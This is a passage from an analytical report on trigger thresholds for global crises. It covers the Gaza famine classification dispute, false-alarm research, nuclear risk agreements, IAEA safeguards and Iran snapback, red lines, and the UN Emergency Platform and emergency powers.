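Israel's government, which was fighting in Gaza and controlled access to it, rejected the finding. In *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), its foreign ministry and the military body that oversees aid to Gaza alleged "serious methodological flaws". Much of the wider argument concerned arm measurements, which health workers had used because they could not weigh and measure a random sample of children. The committee answered in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza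 Analyses* (2025). Nine surveys from the region showed malnutrition rates about 1.9 times higher by weight and height than by arm measurement. The usual threshold of 30 per cent by weight and height therefore corresponds to about 16 per cent by arm measurement, close to the 15 per cent the committee had applied. It had used the same threshold in all five reviews and had found malnutrition at the famine level in only one.

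Late records added to the confusion, because health workers kept uploading measurements after the committee had received its copy of the data. Anyone who repeated the calculation later got slightly different percentages. The committee maintains that the differences were too small to change any result. Its defence is persuasive on both points, but the dispute shows that politics can still affect a numerical rule when one side in a war can limit what anyone measures.

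No treaty or fund obliges anyone to act on a famine classification, but the committee describes a cycle in Gaza in which more supplies entered after a warning, malnutrition eased, and supplies then fell again. It argues that a projection that prompts enough aid to prevent a famine should count as a success, not a mistake. That is reasonable, but it makes projections hard to check, as in Somalia in 2020.

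By October 2026, child malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, Sudan, according to the International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*. But high malnutrition alone is not enough for a famine classification, and the IPC's alert, reproduced in allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026), warned of a growing risk of famine. Donors that wait for a famine classification before paying are using a very late trigger.

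### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Designers often accept late triggers because they fear that false alarms will destroy trust. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from American storms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people in areas of the United States where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. This is consistent with people ignoring warnings, but the study did not observe what people did.

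Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reached a different conclusion in *Crying Wolf* (1998), after surveying people in South Carolina who had lived through two hurricane evacuations in one summer. The first storm had largely missed them, but few gave this as a reason for staying home the second time. Evacuations are rare and people can see on television how close a hurricane came, so they may forgive a near miss more easily than a siren followed by nothing.

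*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, describes a laboratory experiment on decisions about icy roads. More false alarms reduced trust and compliance, but only slightly. Telling people the probability improved their decisions more than cutting false alarms did. Together, these studies suggest that warning fatigue is real but too small to justify waiting for near certainty. None of them tested ministers or donors, who may react differently when a false alarm has cost them money.

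### Combining a formula with judgement

Formulas work best when an instrument can measure the danger immediately and nobody with a stake controls the data. Within hours of the 2010 Haiti earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund announced that it would pay, because its trigger was based broadly on the earthquake's magnitude. A formula can also trigger action sooner than a hesitant committee. If the Ebola insurance had required only 250 deaths, it would have paid about seven months before WHO declared the Kivu epidemic an emergency.

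Formulas work poorly for dangers without precedent, because their designers need past cases to choose the trigger level and tend to prepare for the last disaster. Even for a familiar danger, a formula can become outdated within a few years, as happened in Malawi when farmers changed their seed.

One hybrid uses a formula to force a decision. When the IPC's data indicate a possible famine, this triggers an expert review, so a government can't stop the experts from meeting simply by objecting. Such a rule also needs a deadline, or the meeting may drag on while people die.

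Another approach lets people correct the formula's misses. The PEF's cash fund did this for Ebola, and Food Security Portal describes crop insurance that sends an auditor when farmers report losses the index missed. Madhav and colleagues want such funds to have written rules so that countries can predict when the funds will pay. They know of no epidemic scheme that corrects false alarms in a similar way. Correcting only misses makes sense for small payments, because an unnecessary payment does less harm than a missed one, but it doesn't make sense for border closures.

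A fund can also rely on another organisation's judgement. The vaccine organisation Gavi has a $500 million fund for which a PHEIC declaration is one of the triggers, though a committee makes the final decision. Using a declaration is simpler than using a formula and can cover a new disease. But once money depends on a declaration, the official who makes it will face more pressure, and Madhav and colleagues warn that the problem is worse if that official's own agency receives some of the money.

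For a danger that could become a global catastrophe, it is sensible to automate cheaper responses more than expensive ones. The same two-country laboratory finding that could oblige WHO's committee to meet could also automatically release $20 million for testing, while governments would still have to vote on spending $2 billion.

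## Nuclear war and nuclear weapons: triggers based on events and materials

No agreement obliges governments to act when the probability of nuclear war reaches a stated level. Forecasters publish estimates of that probability, but even a good estimate would make a poor trigger. It would largely be an estimate of what the governments intend, and each may have a reason to mislead the others about its intentions.

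Announcing the estimate could also make war more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would lose 100 units if its enemy struck first but only 60 if it struck first, because its attack would destroy some of the enemy's missiles. Striking first gives the smaller expected loss once the country puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. This is the cost-loss rule again, except that the protective measure is itself a nuclear war. If an international body announced a probability of 70 per cent and both governments believed it, each would have a reason to attack and would know that the other had one too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

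Governments have agreed on triggers based on events and materials, such as an accident, a missile launch or a missing quantity of plutonium.

### Agreements to talk

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link, the hotline, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. According to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, their 1971 agreement required each country to notify the other immediately if a risk of nuclear war arose from an accident with a nuclear weapon or from unidentified objects on its early warning systems. Each also had to announce in advance any missile launch beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

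This trigger depends on a government reporting its own mistakes. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the Soviet government kept the incident secret for years. The 1971 agreement arguably required the Soviet government to tell Washington at once, but Washington had no way of knowing that the false alarm had happened.

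The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which took effect on 22 June 1973, has a much broader trigger. Article IV applies whenever relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, or between either of them and another country, "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict" (United Nations, 1974). The two must then "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. The agreement lists no warning signs, so each government decides for itself whether a risk has appeared.

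The first test came four months later, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 and the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides. After a UN ceasefire on 22 October, Israeli forces trapped Egypt's Third Army. Declassified records at the National Security Archive show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to protest, and that Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, had given Israel what the archive calls a virtual green light to break the ceasefire.

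On 24 October Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own. That night Kissinger and the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, raised the alert level of US forces around the world to Defcon 3 to deter the Soviets from doing so. Washington did not answer the letter until some hours later. The reply, in Nixon's name, cited the 1973 agreement's article against threats of force but not its article on consultation.

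Accounts differ on who chose the alert and why. Nixon's memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), describe it as a deliberate choice: "Words were not making our point". Kissinger says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* that he tried to reach Nixon that evening and was told the president had gone to bed. The news agency JTA reports that declassified CIA papers point to intelligence that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt as a further cause. If that was the fear, it was the kind of suspicion that Article IV was meant to clear up.

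The crisis ended within days. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, recalled that the leaders decided not to answer the alert with one of their own. An article summarised by Russia Matters concludes that Soviet behaviour in the crisis was bad crisis management, not an attempt to undermine American influence. The two governments exchanged messages throughout, so the hotline was useful, but there is little sign that the duty to consult changed what either did. Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreement, later wrote that it had achieved little that was positive.

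Narrower agreements have a better record. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report that staff test the line between the centres every two hours. They argue that the centres have proved their worth, though they grant that the contribution is hard to measure. Under a 1988 agreement (text in Russian Life, 2009), each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The notices take little effort, and neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack.

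Even simple launch notifications can fail. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had warned Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles.

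### Nuclear accidents

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity before the Soviet government had announced anything. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months. The convention requires a state to notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if an accident has caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state.

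The convention sets no radiation level above which an accident must be reported, and the state where it happened makes the first judgement. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily and the five nuclear powers of the time said they would.

Japan informed the IAEA about the Fukushima accident on the day it began, in March 2011. A few weeks later, South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without telling it first. A harder case came in 2017, when stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. Even if Masson's group is right, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone, because the amounts that reached other countries were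 too small to endanger health. Limiting the duty to accidents that could harm other countries spares governments from reporting every leak, but it also lets them stay silent about a serious accident if the wind carries little radioactive material abroad.

### How much uranium or plutonium matters

The most precise numbers in nuclear agreements concern materials. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is roughly how much material a state would need before the agency could no longer rule out that it could build a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts.

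| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Metal enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors need to find a diversion before the state can finish a weapon, so the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material.

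Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms as the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon, while the IAEA uses 8. If the lower figure is right, a state could divert enough for a weapon without reaching the amount that inspections are designed to detect. But halving the IAEA's figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is short of money. The threshold therefore reflects the agency's budget as well as physics, and its members treat any change as a political question.

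In Iran, inspectors can't measure the quantity at all. In June 2025 the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The uranium was in a compound with a conversion time of one to three weeks. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since Israel and the United States attacked them that month, and Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran was still refusing to let them in in November 2026. The conversion time assumes that a state has all the factories it needs, which may no longer be true of Iran, but 17 months without access is far longer than any detection time in the table.

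### From the inspectors to the Security Council

A missing significant quantity has no automatic consequence. The inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors from 35 states. The board votes on whether a state has broken its obligations, and the agency's statute requires the board to report a breach to the UN Security Council. In practice the board often votes separately on making that report, and it can delay doing so.

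The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, but it must have planned so large an operation well before, so the finding is unlikely to have caused the attack. The board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose action. Both countries can veto any substantive decision.

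Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the UN Security Council can determine that there is a "threat to the peace", which allows it to order sanctions or authorise force. The Charter does not define such a threat, so this trigger depends on at least nine of the fifteen members voting for action and none of the five permanent members vetoing it. The Council can act within days. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

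In 2017 the UN Security Council tried to commit itself in advance by deciding that if North Korea tested another nuclear device or intercontinental missile, it "will take action" to restrict the country's oil imports further. North Korea resumed such missile tests in 2022. Nobody seriously disputed that the tests had happened, but the new restrictions still required a vote. The United States proposed a resolution to impose them, and thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it.

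### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this weakness. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to continue lifting them. A veto would then block the relief and not the sanctions. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the procedure, which France, Germany and Britain used in 2025:

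| Step | Rule | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A participant in the deal tells the Council of "significant non-performance" | The three governments did so on 28 August |
| Draft | If no member proposes to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must | South Korea, as president, introduced a draft on 8 September |
| Vote | The draft needs nine votes and no veto | It got four on 19 September, with nine against |
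| Result | If no draft passes within 30 days of the notice, the sanctions return | They returned on 27 September |

Security Council Report records that China and Russia also proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same vote on 26 September. Neither draft came near the nine votes needed to pass, so no member had to use a veto. The reversal still decided the outcome, because under the usual procedure China or Russia could have vetoed new sanctions even if every other member had voted for them.

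Snapback combined a declared trigger with an automatic consequence. The trigger, "significant non-performance", has no numerical definition, but by 2025 Iran was clearly in breach. It had more than 40 times the agreed amount of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to 60 per cent instead of the permitted 3.67. Iran had been exceeding the limits for about six years. The Europeans had begun the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. One likely reason for the delay is that snapback could only restore all the sanctions at once. Using it meant giving up what was left of the deal, and Iran was threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in response. A tiered threshold that restored a few sanctions at a time might have been easier to use.

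Under the exit rule, the option to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to decide whether to use it. Russia would take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month. The Europeans offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they judged that Iran had not done enough.

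States also disputed who could use the trigger. When the United States tried in 2020, most Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal in 2018. In 2025 China, Iran and Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right too, by keeping some sanctions of their own and skipping steps in the dispute procedure. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to be back in force. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, Russia and China still denied this in June 2026 and tried to stop the Council from meeting on the subject.

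Enforcement has suffered because it requires further decisions. Snapback restored a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to look for violations, but the Council never approved the panel's members. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) describes an American attempt to set up a replacement. Governments that want an automatic trigger would also have to make the appointment of inspectors and experts automatic.

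Snapback did not bring the inspectors back either. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect. Military attacks came both before and after the sanctions returned, so the effect of the sanctions alone on Iran's behaviour is impossible to measure.

### Red lines

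A red line is a public warning that a particular act will bring a response. It has the same parts as a trigger threshold, but one government usually declares it alone. The political scientist Dan Altman argues that rivals often look for gaps in a red line instead of crossing it, and that lines are weakest when they are imprecise, incomplete, arbitrary or hard to verify.

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line on a cartoon bomb at the UN General Assembly to mark the point at which Iran would have enough 20 per cent enriched uranium for a weapon after further enrichment, usually put at about 240 kilograms. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it to another chemical form, but meanwhile installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The line may have limited the stock of 20 per cent enriched uranium, but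 it covered only one route to a bomb.

President Obama's line on Syria was much vaguer. In August 2012 he said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around or in use would change his calculus. He did not say how many that was or what he would do. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more aid. On 21 August an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government put the death toll at more than 1,400.

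Obama prepared air strikes, but after Britain's parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. In September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014.

The line clearly failed to deter Syria. The small attacks look like attempts to test it, although only the Syrian leadership knows how much it thought about American threats. But the prospect of air strikes probably helped produce the agreement, which eliminated far more chemicals than bombing could have. Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in April 2017.

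In its 2013 resolution on Syria, the UN Security Council decided that any further use of chemical weapons would lead to measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In February 2017, after investigators had blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks, Russia and China vetoed sanctions, as they later did in the case of North Korea. After the sarin attack in April 2017, the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base on its own.

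Political scientists disagree about whether Obama's hesitation weakened American threats elsewhere. Daryl Press studied Cold War and earlier crises and found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo later found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

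### The case for ambiguity

Many deterrence theorists prefer not to set precise thresholds because, they argue, a rival that knows exactly what will bring retaliation also knows what won't. A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose a rival gains one unit from each step of aggression, up to 150 steps, and incurs a single penalty if it crosses the threshold. The relevant penalty is the expected one, which is its size multiplied by the chance that anyone imposes it.

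| Expected penalty | Line known to be at 100 steps | Line equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Rival takes all 150 steps | Rival takes all 150 steps |
| 50 to 100 | Rival stops at 100 | Rival takes all 150 steps |
| Above 100 | Rival stops at 100 | Rival stops at 50 |

With a vague line, each step past 50 adds a 1 per cent chance of the penalty, which outweighs the gain from that step only if the expected penalty is above 100. Ambiguity therefore helps a government if its threat is severe and believable, and hurts it otherwise. The case for ambiguity is strongest with nuclear retaliation, because even a small chance of it is a large expected penalty. Obama's threat over Syria was much less certain, so a clear line with a stated consequence would probably have been better.

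Even severe threats have a mixed record. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, set fire to Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition. Iraq did not use the weapons, but it burned more than 600 oil wells. Scott Sagan, who studied the case, warned that a government that makes such vague threats may also feel obliged to carry them out, even if it meant them as a bluff. A rival can also misjudge which actions might bring retaliation, and with nuclear weapons a mistake could kill millions of people in countries that had no part in the dispute.

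### Proposals for nuclear risk triggers

One proposal is to agree on warning signs that would oblige nuclear-armed states to consult each other. Obvious candidates would be direct fighting between two of them, a nuclear test, or an attack on early warning satellites. Such a list would remove the main weakness of Article IV, which leaves each government to decide whether there is a risk. Like other red lines, the list would have gaps, so it would need a general clause for unforeseen dangers.

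A change in alert status is harder to use as a trigger. Other countries can see bombers disperse or submarines leave port, but missiles that are always ready to launch look the same at every level of alert. In February 2022 President Putin announced that he was putting Russia's nuclear forces on a special regime of duty, but American officials said they saw little change in what the forces were doing. A trigger based on announcements would have been met, while one based on observed movements probably would not. A trigger based on alert status could also reward threats, because a government could raise its alert level to force others into talks.

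Joint crisis centres are the oldest of these ideas. In the early 1980s the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where American and Soviet officers would work side by side, but the two governments built separate ones. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado to guard against false alarms caused by computer faults. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches. It never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

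The argument for ambiguity is much weaker against these proposals than against red lines, because the proposals would trigger talks rather than retaliation. A government can refuse to say when it would use nuclear weapons and still promise to answer the hotline within an hour of a listed event. It would lose little by talking after a false alarm, so the list could include events that seldom lead to war. The 1973 crisis suggests adding a rule that leaders must contact the other side before raising their alert level, unless an attack is already under way. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, and a government that expected to be attacked would probably ignore it, but it might have given Kissinger a reason to answer Brezhnev's letter before the alert.

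## One trigger for all dangers: the United Nations Emergency Platform and its critics

The triggers for asteroids, epidemics and famines each cover one kind of danger, so a new kind of disaster might fit none of them. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a single trigger for every kind of crisis, called the Emergency Platform.

Guterres proposed the platform in the report *Our Common Agenda* and gave the details in a policy brief, the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and scientists. It would be a set of procedures that officials write in advance and use when needed, not a permanent body.

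The brief defines a "complex global shock" as an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and has knock-on effects in several sectors, such as health, trade and finance. Guterres gave COVID-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living as two recent examples. Rising prices affected more than a billion people but killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so the term covers much more than global catastrophes. The brief's list of possible future shocks includes pandemics, cyberattacks, events in outer space and unforeseen risks, but not nuclear war.

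### How the trigger disappeared

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) on 22 September. Its Action 54 is what remains of the Emergency Platform proposal.

| | Report, 2021 | Policy brief, 2023 | Pact, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Scale and magnitude of the crisis | Severity, reach, complexity, and whether existing bodies can cope | Disruption to many countries and people, across several sectors |
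| Level | Left for later | "Sufficient", with no numbers | "Severely disruptive", with no numbers |
| Decider | None, because the trigger would be automatic | Secretary-General, after consulting others | None |
| Consequence | A joint response by governments, agencies, lenders, companies and experts | The same, with firm commitments from participants and staff on loan | Secretary-General considers how to improve the UN's response |
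| Exit rule | Left for later | A fixed term that the Secretary-General may extend | None |

Guterres called the trigger automatic in 2021 and 2023, but the brief described a declared trigger. The Secretary-General would have weighed the four factors and consulted the president of the General Assembly, the governments concerned and the relevant agencies, none of whom could have vetoed the decision.

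The definition also makes the trigger late, because the event must already have disruptive consequences. An asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in ten years might not qualify, since it would not yet have harmed anyone.

Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, reproduces two of the negotiating drafts. The May 2024 draft asked the Secretary-General to convene emergency platforms. The July draft asked only for procedures, including criteria for starting and ending a platform. According to Hoffman, the draft of 27 August still contained the proposal, and he expected governments to agree on some kind of coordinating mechanism. Less than four weeks later, the final text asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" within existing authorities and included no platform, procedures, criteria or time limit.

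Smaller changes also narrowed the idea. In the drafts, the Secretary-General would "coordinate" the multilateral system, but in the Pact he only promotes its coordination. The 2023 definition of a complex global shock referred to a large share of the world's population, and the Pact added a large share of countries. A disaster confined to India could therefore affect more than a sixth of humanity and still fall outside the Pact's definition. The Pact also specifies that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, although its effects may spread across several sectors.

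### Little sign of progress since

The United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a page that tracks this part of the Pact, reports that officials have set up an internal task team, due by April 2025, and written a short "elements paper", due by June. The paper maps existing mechanisms, proposes definitions and sets out how to involve governments. The Secretary-General's office planned to consult governments in the last quarter of 2025.

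There is no public sign that governments agreed on anything in 2026. Guterres listed the Pact's achievements that year in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Informal Meeting of the General Assembly Plenary* without mentioning a response to global shocks. IISD's (2026) account of a General Assembly stocktake on 14 July does not mention one either. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) proposes ten "flagship commitments" for governments to complete before the Pact's 2028 review, and Action 54 is not among them. Talks may be continuing in private, but the idea does not seem to be a priority.

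Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed told the July meeting that a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted supplies of energy, food and fertiliser. This was a possible test case for the platform, since the 2023 brief had listed disruption to global flows of goods among the possible shocks. But without an agreed trigger, nobody had a duty to decide whether the crisis qualified.

### Four objections

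Some governments thought the platform would duplicate existing bodies, since WHO already leads on disease and other agencies lead on food and refugees. Others pointed out that the Secretary-General can already call people together. Guterres convened a group on food, energy and finance in April 2022, within about two months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly later welcomed the group.

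Guterres replied that the agencies work sector by sector and that the platform would leave day-to-day operations to them. COVID-19 partly supports this reply, because the unequal distribution of vaccines was a problem of trade, money and politics as well as health. But the 2022 group shows that the Secretary-General already had the power to convene, so an agreed trigger would mainly have created an expectation that he would use it.

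The strongest critics were China and the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, although Hoffman found that none of them dismissed the idea entirely. They feared interference in their internal affairs. They were also likely to object that a shock would count as global only when it hurt rich countries, so a debt crisis that ruined dozens of poor ones might never qualify. The platform would have had no power to enter a country or give orders to its government, which largely addresses the fear of interference. The second objection still stands, because the Secretary-General would have decided case by case which shocks counted as global.

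Critics also disagreed about how vague the trigger should be. Guterres avoided numbers because he thought they could mislead, while others wanted a numerical threshold to keep politics out of the decision. Existing alarms could provide a compromise. For example, a pandemic emergency, or a 10 per cent chance of impact by a large asteroid, would oblige the Secretary-General to announce within a week whether he would convene a platform, and why. He would keep his discretion, including the power to act on a danger that has no alarm, but he could not avoid the decision by staying silent.

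The hardest objection to answer is the lack of money. The platform would have started with existing funds and borrowed staff. Hoffman reports that 35 to 45 per cent of the UN's humanitarian funding needs routinely went unmet. Budgets have since shrunk, with development aid falling by 23.1 per cent from 2024 to 2025, according to the Stimson Center. allAfrica's *UN Calls for Stepped-Up Commitments to Global Emergency Fund* reports that 40 donors announced just over $300 million for 2026 for CERF, the UN's emergency fund, which amounts to less than 4 cents for each person alive.

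Money may be easier to raise for a named danger because donors can see what they would be paying for. FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026) describes a scheme for climate shocks alone, which aims to secure access to more than $3 billion and protect 75 million people by 2030. The scheme does not yet have this money.

### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

A wider objection than these practical ones is that emergencies enlarge the authority of international organisations, which then keep it. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examined six cases involving WHO, the UN Security Council and the European Union. In some, exceptional powers became permanent, which he calls a ratchet effect, while in others a backlash reversed or limited them. He argues that the outcome depended on whether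 supporters or critics made the more convincing case about the powers' proportionality.

The SARS outbreak of 2003 is an example of a ratchet, in which powers used in an emergency become permanent. The health regulations at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, but WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto despite Canada's protests. Two years later, governments wrote the power to issue such recommendations into the new regulations. The Security Council went further within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. The order had no end date and is still in force. In 2010 euro-area governments set up a three-year rescue fund, and in 2012 they opened a permanent one.

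Resistance can limit such powers, as it did with the Security Council's list of terrorism suspects. The Council froze suspects' assets without giving them a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated the rights of one suspect, Yassin Kadi, by enforcing the freeze. The following year the Council kept its power to list people but created the post of ombudsperson to review requests for removal.

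Jonathan White, a political theorist, adds in *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) that emergency rule is especially hard to challenge in the EU. Leaders present their measures as unavoidable and often agree on them informally across several institutions, so the public can't easily tell who is responsible. Luke Kemp, who also proposed the tail risk treaty, argues that public panic is less dangerous in a disaster than what he calls the "stomp reflex," the tendency of people in power to respond to a threat by seizing more control.

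Some of the best statistical evidence on emergency powers concerns national governments. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Other differences between the countries could also explain the result, and it may not apply to organisations that have no police or army.

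The case studies show that a ratchet can happen but not how often it does, because Kreuder-Sonnen chose cases in which organisations had already taken exceptional powers. COVID-19, the worst pandemic in a century, is an important counterexample. WHO's recommendations are still non-binding, and eleven states rejected even the modest changes of 2024. Lasting authority is also not always abuse. Governments negotiated the post-SARS rules openly, and few would want to go back to a list of three diseases.

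The Emergency Platform would have given the Secretary-General little power to abuse. He would mainly have gained power over UN agencies and international lenders, which were to "cooperate with and report to" him during a crisis. The critique matters much more for triggers that would let someone close borders, seize supplies or ban a technology.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A fixed term is the usual safeguard, but it is weak if the person who holds the power can also renew it. The 2023 brief would have let the Secretary-General extend a platform "for such time as necessary". Renewal can become routine, as it did with WHO's polio recommendations. US presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

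The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each extension of a national emergency should need a larger majority in the legislature, rising from a simple majority to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent. If the General Assembly used this rule and all 193 members voted, the first extension would need 97 votes and the last 155. Governments would find it hard to keep an emergency going out of habit. But 39 states could end a response that was still needed, and under Ackerman's timetable they could do so well within a year. The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years.

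Another safeguard is to separate whoever declares an emergency from whoever gains power from it. In the Roman Republic, a consul named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, for no more than six months. Under the 2023 brief, the Secretary-General would have declared the emergency, led the response and decided when it ended. Instead, a panel of scientists could declare the emergency, the General Assembly could vote on extensions, and the Secretary-General would only lead the response. To avoid delay, the rules might let him act alone for the first 30 days.

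The brief also required regular reports to the General Assembly. An independent review would be a stronger check, since the Secretary-General would otherwise be reporting on himself. The review of the 2009 influenza pandemic criticised WHO's pandemic phases, which WHO later replaced. A review comes too late to undo a bad decision, but officials who expect one have a reason to keep records and explain their decisions.

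Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the EU should write its emergency rules in advance, so that leaders don't invent them during a crisis. But a ready-made procedure risks making emergencies more common. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. It should therefore be easy to declare an emergency when this leads only to a meeting, but hard when it leads to compulsion.

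### What existing law covers

The need for a general trigger depends partly on how many dangers already have their own arrangements. Rhodes and Kemp surveyed these arrangements danger by danger in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024). They did the work in 2019, so their account of AI is out of date, but most of the other gaps they found remain.

| Danger | What existing arrangements cover | Main gaps |
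|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Detection, warning and planning | Preparing for an impact |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Monitoring of disease; a ban on the weapons | Weak national health systems; no inspections under the weapons ban |
| Climate change | Emissions, adaptation and finance | Tipping points and extreme warming |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | A non-binding moratorium; a ban on hostile use | Binding rules on research and peaceful use |
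| Nuclear war | Arms control, testing and the spread of weapons | Coping with the aftermath |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of scientists | No responsible world body; no standard alert levels |
| Unknown dangers | Some foresight work and general monitoring | Almost everything else |

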